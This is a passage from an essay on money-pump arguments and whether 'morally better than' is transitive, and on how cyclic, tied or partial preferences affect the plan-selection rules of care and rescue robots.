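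The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees what is coming can refuse to trade. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, works this out by backward induction, predicting the last choice first and reasoning back from there. Mr. S. would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave him an assistant professor who had paid $75. He therefore refuses the second trade. Knowing that he will refuse it, he accepts the first, pays $25 for a job he prefers, and stops.

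This defence works because a refusal ends the dealings. Rabinowicz therefore imagines a department head who repeats any offer that Mr. S. refuses, up to three offers in all. Mr. S. will accept whatever offer comes last, since nothing follows it, and the same reasoning then applies to the offer before. If he refuses the first offer, he will make the other two trades and end up a full professor, having paid $50. If he accepts it, he will make all three trades and end up back where he started, as an assistant professor, having paid $75. He prefers the second outcome, so he makes all three trades even though he foresees the result.

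Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a weakness in this reply, which assumes that Mr. S. would stay rational, and trust himself to stay rational, even after making an irrational choice. They designed a new pump to avoid the problem. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a pump of this kind in which Mr. S. starts as a full professor and receives up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the dealings.

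| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First: pay $25 and keep his job | full professor, $25 poorer | associate professor, through the second offer |
| Second: swap for associate | associate professor | assistant professor, through the third offer |
| Third: swap for assistant | assistant professor | full professor |

In each row, he prefers the result of accepting, so he takes the first offer and pays $25 for a job he could have kept for free by refusing three times. The argument now needs only the weaker assumption that he stays rational, and expects to remain so, as long as he has made no irrational choice.

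### What the argument needs and what it leaves open

Besides this kind of foresight, Gustafsson's argument relies on five premises:

1. Someone who prefers one option to another would pay at least a small amount to get it.
2. What it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open, and not on earlier choices or lost opportunities.
3. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
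4. The sequence of offers is possible.
5. If preferences force someone to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Because of the fifth premise, it doesn't matter how rarely anyone meets a money pump. The premise also means that we can learn little from the argument about how much harm cyclic preferences do in practice. Gustafsson does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, or that acyclic ones are useful.

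Rabinowicz accepts that the pump works but denies that it proves cyclic preferences irrational. Someone can have good grounds for each preference, and those grounds remain even if the preferences can be exploited. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that getting rid of a cycle also means losing something. Mr. S. would have to give up one of his three preferences, and he may care about it more than he cares about $25.

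The pump in the table also works only against cycles. If Mr. S. were indifferent between the assistant and full professorships, he would have no reason to accept the third offer, so the reasoning would fail at its first step. Gustafsson has other arguments against ties that are not transitive, but they need more premises.

### Paying in distance and time

A robot can lose out in the same way even when nobody is trying to exploit it. The earlier example used a rule that compares two plans by the hazard on which they differ most. It ranked x over y, y over z, and z over x. Suppose a robot uses this rule to choose which of three waiting places to lead a person to. The places are the same distances from the three hazards as in that example, which puts them 2.65 m apart. Other people come and go, so one place is always taken. The robot and the person start at x and walk at 0.04 m/s.

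| Time | Free places | Robot's choice | Total distance on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | x and z | z | 2.65 m |
| 66 s | z and y | y | 5.29 m |
| 132 s | y and x | x | 7.94 m |

After 198 seconds they are back at x. If z is free again and y is taken, the robot sets off for z a second time.

The place they were in was free every time they left it, so nothing forced them to move. A robot with a fixed, transitive ranking might also have to leave a place that somebody else needed. But whenever it left a free place, it would go to one that ranked higher, so a series of such moves could never bring it back to where it started.

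Foresight helps little here because the robot does not know which places will be free next. In the philosophical argument, this ignorance would excuse the robot, because losing out through lack of information is not a sign of irrationality. But the person has still walked 8 m for nothing.

Memory might help a machine avoid cycling. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether these arguments should assume an agent that ignores its own past choices. That assumption is accurate for the best-plan rule. The robot that Bremner and colleagues built logs its decisions, but it compares only the current plans, using only their current numbers.

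### Switching between two consistent rankings

A transitive ranking prevents such loops only if it stays the same, but Bremner and colleagues' robot uses a ranking that can change from one second to the next. When the robot estimates that the person is close to danger, its last criterion is walking distance, which favours intercept point P over Q. Otherwise the last criterion is waiting time, which favours Q over P.

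The following example is derived from those rules and did not happen in the trials. Suppose the robot counts the person as close to danger when they are within 2.2 m of it, and P and Q tie on all the higher criteria. The person walks towards the danger at 2 cm a second, and the measurements are off by up to 3 cm.

| Time | Actual distance to danger | Measured distance | Close to danger? | Robot's target |
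|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.22 m | 2.23 m | no | Q |
| 1 s | 2.20 m | 2.19 m | yes | P |
| 2 s | 2.18 m | 2.21 m | no | Q |
| 3 s | 2.16 m | 2.15 m | yes | P |

The robot changes its target three times in three seconds, although its ranking is transitive and has a best plan every time.

These switches would delay the robot very little, since P and Q are only 0.2 m apart and it would walk in nearly the same direction towards either. They would also stop if the robot came closer to Q than to P, because both criteria would then favour Q. If the targets were in opposite directions, though, the robot would keep stepping 4 cm one way and 4 cm back, using up the available waiting time without ever arriving.

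Model checking would not reveal the problem. The designers verified property (7), which requires the robot to eventually choose a plan, but a robot that chooses a different plan every second also satisfies it.

Rabinowicz describes a similar case with two people. A wife prefers y to x and x to z, and her husband prefers z to y. They own everything jointly, and each can trade without asking the other. If they start with x, a trader can swap it for y with the wife, then y for z with the husband, then z for x with the wife, charging a fee each time. Neither has cyclic preferences, but together they pay to get back what they had. The robot's two rankings control the same legs, much as the husband and wife control the same property.

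Davidson and colleagues recognised that choices made at different times can each come from a rational ranking. They suggested that if someone comes to value an option differently, we can treat it as a new option. "P when danger is close" and "P when it is not" would then be two plans, and the rankings would no longer conflict, but the robot would still walk back and forth.

Deciding less often would reduce the switching, but the first rescue depended on the robot's frequent adjustments to its target. Bremner and colleagues also attribute the better interception in the fifth trial partly to frequent replanning. They settled on one decision a second by experiment, because it kept the robot responsive without overloading its controller.

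### Separate levels and switching margins

A common fix is to use separate thresholds for entering and leaving a state. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, so that small fluctuations around 20°C have no effect. Similarly, the robot could start treating the person as close to danger at 2.2 m and stop only when the distance exceeds 2.4 m. In the example above, it would switch from Q to P after one second and then stay with P.

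This does not change the rankings. In any one round the robot either has the belief or lacks it, so it still compares every pair of plans by the same criteria. But between 2.2 m and 2.4 m, its choice now depends on what happened earlier, so two robots in identical positions could choose differently. Someone reading the log would need the earlier rounds to understand the decision.

Separate levels don't help when the noise is in the plans' own numbers. In that case, a designer can add a *switching margin*, so that the robot keeps its current plan unless another is better by more than a set amount. Vanderelst and Winfield's rescue robot had a related safeguard, but its margin applied between the two highest-scoring plans, regardless of which plan the robot was following.

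With margins of 6 seconds for waiting and 0.3 m for walking, the robot would stay with whichever of P and Q it chose first, because Q's wait is only 5 seconds longer and P's walk is only 0.2 m shorter.

A switching margin is a tolerance, so it brings back ties that are not transitive. Suppose three intercept points offer waits of 10, 14 and 18 seconds, and the margin is 6 seconds. A robot heading for the first point would switch to the third, but a robot heading for the second would stay on course because the third is only 4 seconds better. The outcome therefore depends on where the robot was already going.

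This is harmless when the robot compares plans on a single measure. If the true values stay the same and each measurement is off by no more than half the margin, every switch is a real improvement, so the robot cannot return to a plan it has left.

A tolerance meant to prevent switching can cause it when a lower criterion breaks the ties. Plans A, B and C, which leave the person 1.0 m, 1.4 m and 1.8 m from danger, formed a cycle under a tolerance of 0.5 m with ties broken by walking distance. A robot that follows this rule switches from C to B, then to A, and then back to C. As long as the walking distances stay in the same order, it goes through all three plans every three seconds, even with perfect measurements.

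The designer can avoid this in at least two ways. One is to put a margin only on the last criterion, since there is no lower criterion to complete a cycle. The robot still responds at once to any difference in safety that its cutoffs register, even if the difference is only noise.

Alternatively, the robot can rank the plans without any margin, find the best one, and then check whether it is enough of an improvement to justify switching. C is the best of the three by exact distance to danger. A robot following A would switch to C and stay there, while one following B would keep B, because C is only 0.4 m safer. Every switch is to a higher-ranked plan in a transitive ranking, so the robot cannot loop. The drawback is that it may leave the person up to half a metre closer to danger than necessary, even though it has found a safer plan. A designer has to decide whether steadier behaviour justifies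 that.

### Commitment to a plan

A robot can also commit to a plan and stop comparing it with others until the plan is finished or something specific goes wrong. The robot with the three waiting places would then walk from x to z and stay there as long as z was free.

In the debate about money pumps, this is called *resolute choice*, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended. A resolute Mr. S. would decide at the start to remain a full professor and would refuse all three offers. Gustafsson objects that Mr. S. would prefer to accept the third offer when it came, and that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference just because of an earlier plan. Carlsmith doesn't accept this objection, and imagines someone with cyclic preferences who picks an option, makes a plan to get it and sticks to the plan. Rabinowicz regards resoluteness as a useful ability but not a requirement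 of rationality.

Much of this dispute does not apply to a robot, because its designer can write a program in which a stored plan takes precedence over new comparisons, and can judge that program by how well the robot behaves.

However, a resolute person facing a "vicious" cycle has no plan to commit to. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if no option in it is worth choosing from the whole set, and "benign" if at least one is. Under the best-plan rule, every cycle at the top is vicious, so the robot would select nothing if all three waiting places were free at the start.

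The designer also has to decide what the robot commits to. If it committed to walking to a fixed spot, it would lose the corrections that made the first rescue work. It could instead commit to intercepting the person early on their path and keep updating the exact point.

Finally, the robot needs conditions for abandoning a plan, such as the plan no longer keeping the person safe. If that condition is set at a single distance, noisy measurements around it could make the robot drop and resume the plan every few seconds. It therefore needs separate levels too.

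## Whether "morally better than" is transitive

Transitivity makes choosing much easier. In *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste* (2014), the philosopher Larry Temkin gives the example of a buyer who chooses among seven cars using the single pass described earlier, which takes six comparisons. Discarding car A because car B is better is safe only if no other car can be better than B but worse than A.

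The convenience of transitivity does not show that "morally better than" is transitive. If moral betterness contained a cycle, any transitive ranking of the options in it would get at least one comparison wrong. Money pumps do not rule out such a cycle, because someone might sensibly refuse to trade an option for one they know is better, as Stuart Rachels (1998) argues in *Hedonic value*.

### The spectrum argument

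Rachels devised the best-known challenge to transitivity in 1993, and Temkin developed it further. Temkin asks audiences two questions. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. At one lecture, all of the roughly 40 people present chose the shorter pain.

The second question is about two very long lives. One has 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which the person later forgets and which does no lasting damage. The other has 16 mosquito bites a month and no torture. All but one of the audience chose the life without torture, however long the lives might be. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked give the same two answers.

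The next case is a series of long lives, each with 15 bites a month. The first also contains the torture. In each later life, the additional pain is slightly milder than in the life before but lasts several times as long. In the last life, it is one more bite a month for many years. By the first answer, each life is worse than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the first life is therefore better than the last. But by the second answer, the last is better than the first.

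Either at least one of the two answers is wrong or transitivity fails. Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails, but he now calls this an impossibility argument and is undecided about which claim to give up.

The agreement on the first question supports Temkin's argument less than it seems to. He doesn't say how intense the two pains are, and he assumes the answers hold at every intensity. His listeners may have been picturing a serious pain, but the argument works only if their answer also holds for pains hardly worse than an insect bite.

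### Nine headaches

Rachels also gives a more realistic example, since nobody has to choose between lives like these. It consists of nine headaches lasting 5, 10, 20, 40 and 90 minutes, and then 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours. The first is an excruciating migraine. Each later one is somewhat milder than the one before, and the last is only slightly worse than being unconscious. In each case the person is unconscious for the rest of the day, which keeps the comparison fair.

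Rachels judges that each headache is worse overall than the one before, because it lasts about twice as long. But the day-long headache is not worse than the five-minute migraine, and most of the migraine sufferers he asked would choose the day-long one. Transitivity fails whether the day-long headache is tied with the migraine or better than it, though the nine headaches form a cycle only if it is better.

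The earlier theorem implies that if no two headaches are tied, a cycle of nine contains a cycle of three. Suppose the six-hour headache is the first on the list that is better than the migraine. Then the migraine is better than the three-hour headache, which is better than the six-hour one, which is better than the migraine.

This cycle is small enough to arise in practice, but it is harder to believe than the original argument. The six-hour headache is supposed to be worse than the three-hour one, yet better than a migraine that is itself better than the three-hour one. Allowing ties in the middle of the list would avoid this abrupt reversal, but the shortest cycle might then require more than three headaches.

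### Factors that change with the comparison

Temkin explains the conflicting judgements with what he calls the *Essentially Comparative View*. As Dancy (2005) reports in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, a moral idea is essentially comparative if the factors that matter in comparing two options can depend on which options are being compared. For example, length decides which of two pains is worse when they are almost equally intense, but it hardly matters when one is torture and the other an itch.

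The rival *Internal Aspects View* is that an option's own features determine how good it is, whatever we compare it with. If we can also place these amounts of goodness on a line, "better than" is transitive, as it is whenever each plan has a single number for how good it is.

Temkin's account shows how transitivity could fail, but it is not separate evidence that it does. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of 'better than'* offers another explanation of the same judgements, which is that people use a shortcut called similarity-based decision-making and give little weight to any respect in which two options are nearly alike. If so, the judgements are suspect because they may result from bias. Both accounts predict the answers that Temkin's audiences give, so we cannot tell from those answers alone whether people are responding to a real change in what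 matters or just overlooking something.

A different example needs neither long chains nor slight differences. It starts from the principle that one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Someone who does not exist in one of the two outcomes counts as neither better nor worse off. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, applies this to three outcomes that differ in who exists and how well their lives go:

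| Outcome | Alan | Betty | Chico |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | does not exist | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | does not exist |
| 3 | does not exist | 5 | 20 |

Outcome 1 is better than 2 because it is better for Alan, the only person who exists in both. Outcome 2 is better than 3 because it is better for Betty, and 3 is better than 1 because it is better for Chico.

The cycle arises only because each comparison leaves out people who exist in just one of the two outcomes being compared. If we add up everyone's well-being instead, outcomes 2 and 3 tie at 25 and outcome 1 comes last with 15. Rachels would not use this example in his own case against transitivity, because he argues that the well-being of people we might create matters as much as that of existing adults.

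### Is transitivity part of what "better" means?

In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, the philosopher John Broome (1997) treats transitivity as a principle of logic that holds for every comparative, such as "redder than", "cleverer than" and "better than". On his view, no example could show that "better than" is not transitive. Options that we cannot compare are not exceptions. Stonehenge could be neither more nor less impressive than Salisbury Cathedral without violating transitivity, which applies only when one thing is more impressive than a second and the second is more impressive than a third.

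Rachels replies that meanings can be mistaken. People once assumed that any two events either are or are not simultaneous, and this may even have been part of what they meant by "simultaneous", but Einstein's physics showed that there is no such absolute relation. Temkin instead accepts that "better than" has a transitive sense, but holds that it also has a sense in which one outcome is better than another if we have most reason to prefer it. Grammar does not guarantee that this sense is transitive.

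One can easily define a relation that sounds like a comparative but isn't transitive. Muñoz borrows an example from the philosopher Toby Handfield, who calls one person "more ertnog" than another if they are at least two inches taller or, when their heights are closer than that, if they are heavier. Suppose three people are 70, 71 and 72 inches tall and weigh 170, 160 and 150 pounds. The first is more ertnog than the second, the second than the third, and the third than the first. Broome could answer that this is not a true comparative, since nobody is ertnog to any degree. But that leaves open whether the preferences our strongest reasons support are transitive, like "taller than", or can form a cycle, like "more ertnog than".

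Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, makes transitivity harder to give up. He describes a series of 26 lives that each contain both pleasure and pain. The first contains a year of agony and about 101 million years of mild pleasure. At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, while the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The last life contains three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain.

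Someone who accepts the spectrum argument should say that each life is worse than the one before, because both changes are for the worse. They should also say that the first life is bad, since no amount of mild pleasure makes up for a year of agony, and that the last is good. But then somewhere in the series, a life that is not bad must be worse than the bad life just before it. Nebel considers this impossible, because anything worse than something bad must itself be bad.

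The argument depends on that principle, which resembles transitivity. If "bad" just means worse than some neutral outcome, the principle is a special case of transitivity, and Temkin could reject both. Nebel recognises that deriving the principle from transitivity would beg the question, so he supports it in other ways. For example, he points out that anyone taller than a tall person is also tall, by the same standard. He admits that none of his reasons is decisive. Still, it is much easier to imagine that three options form a cycle than that a good life is worse than a bad one.

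### The comparison with sorites arguments

A sorites argument reaches an absurd conclusion through many small steps. If losing a single hair never makes anyone bald, then a person could lose every hair without becoming bald. We know this conclusion is false, even though we cannot say which hair makes the difference. Many people think the spectrum argument fails in the same way.

Friedman (2009), in *Intransitive Ethics*, rejects this objection and the belief that the problem arises only in a limited range of cases. Friedman argues that any ethical theory complex enough to be minimally plausible produces intransitive preferences. Even act utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much well-being they produce, avoids this only in its least plausible version. Friedman considers this a foundational crisis in ethics. Friedman and Danis (2011), in *Intransitivity and Priority Setting*, look for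 a way to avoid the most troubling kind of intransitivity when people set priorities in practice. Their proposal does not depend on any judgement about how to add up different people's gains and losses.

If Friedman is right, the concern extends beyond long chains of strange lives. But a theory that yields intransitive preferences might just need correcting, so we need a further argument for giving up transitivity instead.

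Rachels answers the sorites objection by pointing out that each headache in his list really is worse than the last, whereas each step in a sorites argument seems to make no difference.

Nebel doubts that this difference matters, because some sorites arguments involve several factors. Suppose a person's pulse, blood pressure and blood sugar are all barely within the healthy range. A slight rise in blood sugar would not make the person unhealthy if their pulse became perfect at the same time. But after enough such exchanges, their blood sugar would be far too high and they would no longer be healthy. Each step changes something that matters, yet one of them must take the person from healthy to unhealthy. The spectrum argument similarly trades a little intensity for a lot of time.

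Nebel offers this diagnosis tentatively. If it is correct, at least one pain in the series is not worse than the one before, although nobody can say which.

### Very large numbers

Rachels's other example involves 26 lives. The first contains one year of agony, and each later life contains slightly milder pain than the one before it, for 100 times as long. In the last, the pain is barely worse than unconsciousness but goes on for 10⁵⁰ years. Rachels thinks the last life is no worse than the first.

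Broome has argued that nobody should trust intuitions about very large numbers. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, quotes his remark that even tens of billions of people are "beyond intuition". Someone who tries to imagine billions of years of mild pain may be imagining only a few hundred years, and so may underestimate how bad it would be.

Pummer replies by extrapolating from numbers that people can grasp. Most of us would say that 2 years of torture is worse than 4, 8, 16 or 128 years of very mild pain from a hangnail. If some larger number of years would change our minds, we should grow less confident in that judgment as the number rises, but Pummer finds that many people do not.

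The same method can seem to support the opposite conclusion. A week of hangnail pain may well be worse than one second of torture, two weeks worse than two seconds, and so on. Pummer answers that here people do lose confidence once the torture lasts for minutes or hours. His argument therefore depends on how people's confidence changes, and he doesn't claim it gives any reason to those whose confidence changes differently. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also finds the arguments against these intuitions unconvincing, including those based on psychological evidence.

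Rachels considers a more exact objection. It assumes that a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony, and that the badness of a pain is the sum of the badness of its parts. A year contains about 10.5 million three-second periods, so about 10¹³ years of mild pain would be worse than a year of agony. (Rachels counts 10 billion periods, which gives 10¹⁶ years, but both figures are far smaller than 10⁵⁰.) Rachels denies the first assumption, although he finds it too hard to judge by intuition alone.

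He concedes that the headaches are the stronger of his two examples. Doubts about large numbers do not affect that example, since anyone can imagine five minutes or a day.

### Rejecting one of the steps

The example of the nine headaches has a different weakness. It has only eight steps from the worst migraine to a pain barely worse than unconsciousness, so the steps cannot all be slight. Suppose a headache's badness is its intensity multiplied by its length. The last headache is 288 times as long as the first, so the first is at least as bad only if it is at least 288 times as intense. If intensity fell by the same proportion at each step, it would fall by about half each time, which would cancel out the longer duration. At least one step would then not make the headache worse.

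Rachels would reject this formula because he thinks differences in intensity count for much more once they are large. Even so, the calculation shows that a short list requires large reductions in intensity at each step. More steps would allow smaller reductions, but the headaches would soon become very long. With 20 steps, each doubling the length, the final headache would last about ten years.

Rejecting a step is harder if we also hold that no amount of mild pain is as bad as torture. We would then have to accept that, at some level of pain, a slightly milder pain would never be worse, however long it lasted. Otherwise we could make the pain at every step long enough to be worse than the one before, and by transitivity the mild pain at the end would be worse than torture.

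One way to accept this is to cap how much the lesser goods or evils can add up to. Muñoz takes a model that Temkin once suggested for a series of pains and applies it to populations. Adding lives with little pleasure can raise a population's value only to 1, while adding lives with great pleasure can raise it to 10. A population of barely happy people would improve as it grew but could never overtake a population worth 7. Each population's value is a single number, so the ranking has no cycles, but somewhere along the series a larger population with slightly less happy people is not an improvement.

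Another response, which Nebel attributes to Derek Parfit, Ruth Chang and others, is that in some neighbouring pairs in the series, neither member is better and the two are not equally good, so not every step is a change for the worse. Nebel objects that this response doesn't work for his combined lives, because a good life must be better than a comparable life that is not good.

The remaining option is to reject the judgement about the two ends and accept that enough mosquito bites would be worse than torture. The lone dissenter in Temkin's audience took this view.

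### Cycles from fixed scores

Temkin links failures of transitivity to factors that change from one comparison to another. In a reply to Ingmar Persson, Temkin (2014) maintained that these failures do not come from the Internal Aspects View. Muñoz shows that they can come from that view if an option's value has several parts.

Suppose that a carer has three plans for helping a patient at home. Each has a fixed score for safety, for obedience (how closely it follows the patient's instructions) and for privacy. The scores are the ones that Muñoz uses in an example about three people's tastes in fruit:

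| Value | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Obedience | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 7 | 3 |

Suppose one plan is better than another if it scores higher on most of the three values. Plan x scores higher than y on safety and privacy, y scores higher than z on safety and obedience, and z scores higher than x on obedience and privacy. The plans therefore form a Condorcet cycle, with values in place of voters. The scores stay fixed throughout, and each value counts equally in every comparison. If the carer added the scores instead, x would come first, y second and z third.

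This cycle arises in a small, realistic menu, but it depends on a poor rule. Majority rule ignores how much better one plan is than another, so z would still beat x if x's safety score were 10 million. Muñoz calls it ridiculous to insist that an option better in two ways but vastly worse in a third must be better overall. He uses the rule only to prove that fixed scores do not guarantee transitivity. To guarantee it, the scores must also combine into a single number or something equally well ordered.

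He then looks for a more plausible rule that still allows cycles. One candidate applies to a series of 100 populations, each larger than the last but with a slightly lower quality of life. If two populations differ by at least 99 points in average quality, the one with the higher average is better. Otherwise, the one with more total well-being is better. (The formulas as printed leave out a difference of exactly 99, which is the difference between the first population and the last, but a footnote includes it.)

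The rule ranks the 100th population above the 50th, and the 50th above the 1st, on total well-being, but it ranks the 1st above the 100th on average quality. Three populations are therefore enough for a cycle. The rule is not vague, so the sorites diagnosis does not apply to it.

However, the rule contains a tolerance, with total well-being as a lower criterion, so it has the same structure as the rule Tversky tested on gamblers. Muñoz notes that a fixed threshold of quality (a cutoff) would preserve transitivity, whereas requiring a sufficient difference (a tolerance) does not. People who prioritize quality can therefore avoid the cycle without giving up that priority, although they would have to defend where they put the threshold.

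Temkin gives an everyday example with the same structure. He could have no fireplace, one for about $800, or a slightly more comfortable one for about $1,100. The first seemed worth $800, and the extra comfort of the second seemed worth another $300, but $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any fireplace.

These are three real options, but the judgements are easy to revise. Someone who finds $1,100 too much may decide that another $300 is a greater sacrifice once they have spent $800 than it would be on its own. The extra comfort is then not worth the money, so the cheaper fireplace is best and the cycle disappears.

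Muñoz suggests that fixed scores might account for every alleged failure of transitivity, including Temkin's. Conversely, we can reproduce any cycle with a single number per option if the number may change from pair to pair, for instance by giving the winner of each comparison 1 and the loser 0. Muñoz suspects that two theories can differ even if they agree on every comparison, though some philosophers would say they are the same theory. In the example with Alan, Betty and Chico, outcome 2 is good for Betty whatever we compare it with, so a score that leaves her out whenever the alternative is outcome 1 misses something true about outcome 2.

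## Choosing when ties, gaps or cycles remain

A robot has to act before philosophers settle which judgement in a cycle to give up. The robot that Bremner and colleagues built selects no plan when plans tie for first place or form a cycle at the top. Other rules return a plan in these cases, but each has a drawback.

### Tied plans

Suppose x and y are tied and both are preferred to z. The simplest remedy is to accept any undominated plan. In the robot's program, the check "x is preferred to every other plan" would become "no other plan is preferred to x". Both x and y pass the new check.

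The change preserves the three properties based on Asimov's laws. For example, no plan can leave the person further from danger than the chosen one, because it would be preferred and the chosen plan would then be dominated. The same reasoning covers the other two laws.

The program still has to pick one of the plans that pass. It can take the first in the list, as Bremner and colleagues' library does with rules when several apply at once, or it can draw at random. If two people are in danger and the robot can save only one, a random draw gives each the same chance, whereas a fixed order always favours the person whose rescue is listed first.

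Any of these methods would free the robot from the assumption that no two plans share a value:

- **Undominated plans.** The new check works whether or not there are ties, so the assumption is unnecessary.
- **List position.** With a plan's position in the list as a fifth clause, the original best-plan rule works unchanged.
- **Random draw.** The program can draw one number per plan in each round and use it as the fifth clause. It must not draw again for each pair, because three tied plans would then form a cycle a quarter of the time.

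The last two methods also need ties to be transitive, so the designer has to repair the cutoffs first. In the broken chain, where x is preferred to y and y to z but x and z are tied, breaking the tie with a list that puts z before x would create a cycle. Choosing the first undominated plan on the list avoids the cycle and returns x. But if y becomes unavailable, the same rule returns z, which violates alpha.

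Verification would remain feasible. If all four criteria can have ties and those ties are transitive, three plans allow 13⁴ = 28,561 combinations of comparison results for each of the robot's relations, fewer than the 38,592 that the constrained environment allowed.

The robot decides about once a second, so if it chose randomly between two tied plans each time, it would change its target in half of the rounds. It should keep its current plan while that plan is undominated and choose randomly again only when that plan becomes dominated.

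Finding the undominated plans in a list of five is easy, but Grandi and colleagues consider plans that are sequences of actions, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Comparing two such plans takes polynomial time, but determining whether any plan is better than a given one is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. They therefore suggest looking for methods that find approximately undominated plans.

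### Telling a gap from a tie

An arbitrary choice between two plans is easy to defend if they are equally good. But there can also be a *gap* between plans, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. For example, a care robot might remind a patient again about her medicine or leave her in peace, and neither may seem better.

The small-improvement test distinguishes ties from gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the original careers are not equally good. Similarly, if a gentler reminder is better than the original reminder but still not better than leaving the patient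 in peace, the original choice involves a gap.

A tolerance can produce the same pattern. Under the earlier tolerance of 0.5 m on distance to danger, plan C was preferred to A, but B tied with both. A designer can rule this out by running the test in both directions. Suppose a gentler reminder is not preferred to leaving the patient in peace, and an improved way of leaving her in peace is not preferred to the original reminder. Then no fixed tolerance on a single measure could have produced this result, because the second condition for a semiorder requires at least one of those preferences.

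Some philosophers reject the test's conclusion because they think one option may be better without our knowing it. Others, including Broome, think "better than" is vague, so it is indeterminate which career is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether someone is bald. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

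Chang's case for parity compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, so if a slight change in one artist's creativity can't make two comparable artists incomparable, he is also comparable with Michelangelo. Like a sorites argument, this depends on a principle about small steps, which critics have disputed.

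If the robot merely lacks information about the plans, it may be worth gathering more before choosing, but more information won't produce a winner if the plans are on a par.

The lack of a common unit does not by itself create a gap because, as Chang (2013) points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, we can still rank values by priority. The robot has no exchange rate between a person's safety and obedience, but it can rank any plan that is safer for the person above one that is more obedient.

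Treating a gap as equality can create a cycle. Suppose a robot can give each of three patients an hour of company, 60 minutes of exercise or 65 minutes of it. For every patient, 65 minutes of exercise is better than 60, but company is neither better nor worse than either amount of exercise.

| Plan | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 65 minutes | company | 60 minutes |
| y | 60 minutes | 65 minutes | company |
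| z | company | 60 minutes | 65 minutes |

The rule "prefer a plan that is better for someone and not worse for anyone" can produce a cycle. If plan x is better than plan y for patient 1 and not worse for the others, the rule ranks x above y. It may likewise rank y above z because of patient 2, and z above x because of patient 3.

Hedden notes that many well-known authors state the principle this way, but argues that this version is false because it produces cycles. The correct version replaces "not worse" with "at least as good for everyone else". It ranks none of the three plans above another, so all three are undominated.

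### Extending a partial order

A *strict partial order* is a transitive relation that never ranks two plans both ways but may leave some pairs unranked. Szpilrajn (1930) proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* that any such order can be extended to a total one without reversing a preference.

For a finite menu, a program can complete the ranking one pair at a time. It puts one of two unranked plans above the other. To keep the order transitive, it also puts the upper plan, and everything preferred to it, above the lower plan and everything below that. It repeats this until every pair is ranked. No step can create a cycle, because that would require an existing chain of preferences from the lower plan to the upper one, and by transitivity the two would already have been ranked.

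Lahiri (2002), in *A simple proof of Suzumura's extension theorem for finite domains with applications*, shows that a relation that never ranks two plans each above the other can be extended to a total order if and only if it has no cycles. The method therefore also works for the broken chain, where the only possible order is x, y, z.

Usually several complete orders fit the original preferences, which don't favour any one of them. For example, the robot can give the patient a gentle reminder, give her an ordinary one or leave her in peace, and the only preference is for the gentle reminder over the ordinary one. Leaving her in peace can rank first, second or third, so three orders are possible.

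Drawing one of these orders at random favors reminders, because a reminder comes first in two of the three. Adding a third reminder that is better still raises this to three of four, although the patient's case for being left in peace hasn't changed. Drawing at random from the undominated plans avoids this problem, since only the best reminder and leaving her in peace are undominated, and each has a probability of one half.

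The program should also keep the same order from one round to the next. Suppose the robot plans to give the gentle reminder, then switches to leaving her in peace because a new order puts that first. If the gentle reminder then becomes unavailable and another order puts the ordinary reminder above leaving her in peace, the robot switches again. It ends up planning the ordinary reminder, which is worse than the gentle one it started with.

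### Partly ordered criteria

Gaps can also arise when a designer has ranked only some of the criteria. *Différentiation des modalités du Bien* (Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot, 2023) shows how to derive preferences between actions from such a partial ranking.

In their example, a doctor can treat a patient, which scores 10 for human life, or hand out chocolates to eleven patients, which scores 11 for pleasure. Adding the scores favours the chocolates. The Pareto rule favours an action only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so it favours neither. If human life outranks the pleasure of eating chocolate, their rule favours treating the patient.

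The rule prefers x to y if x is better on at least one criterion and, for every criterion on which y is better, x is better on a criterion ranked above it. Gervois and colleagues prove that this relation is asymmetric and transitive if the ranking of criteria is asymmetric and transitive.

The preference is asymmetric, meaning that two plans x and y can't each be preferred to the other. Among the criteria on which they differ, at least one is not outranked by any other. If that criterion favours x, then y can't be preferred to x, because a criterion favouring y would have to outrank it. The same holds with x and y swapped.

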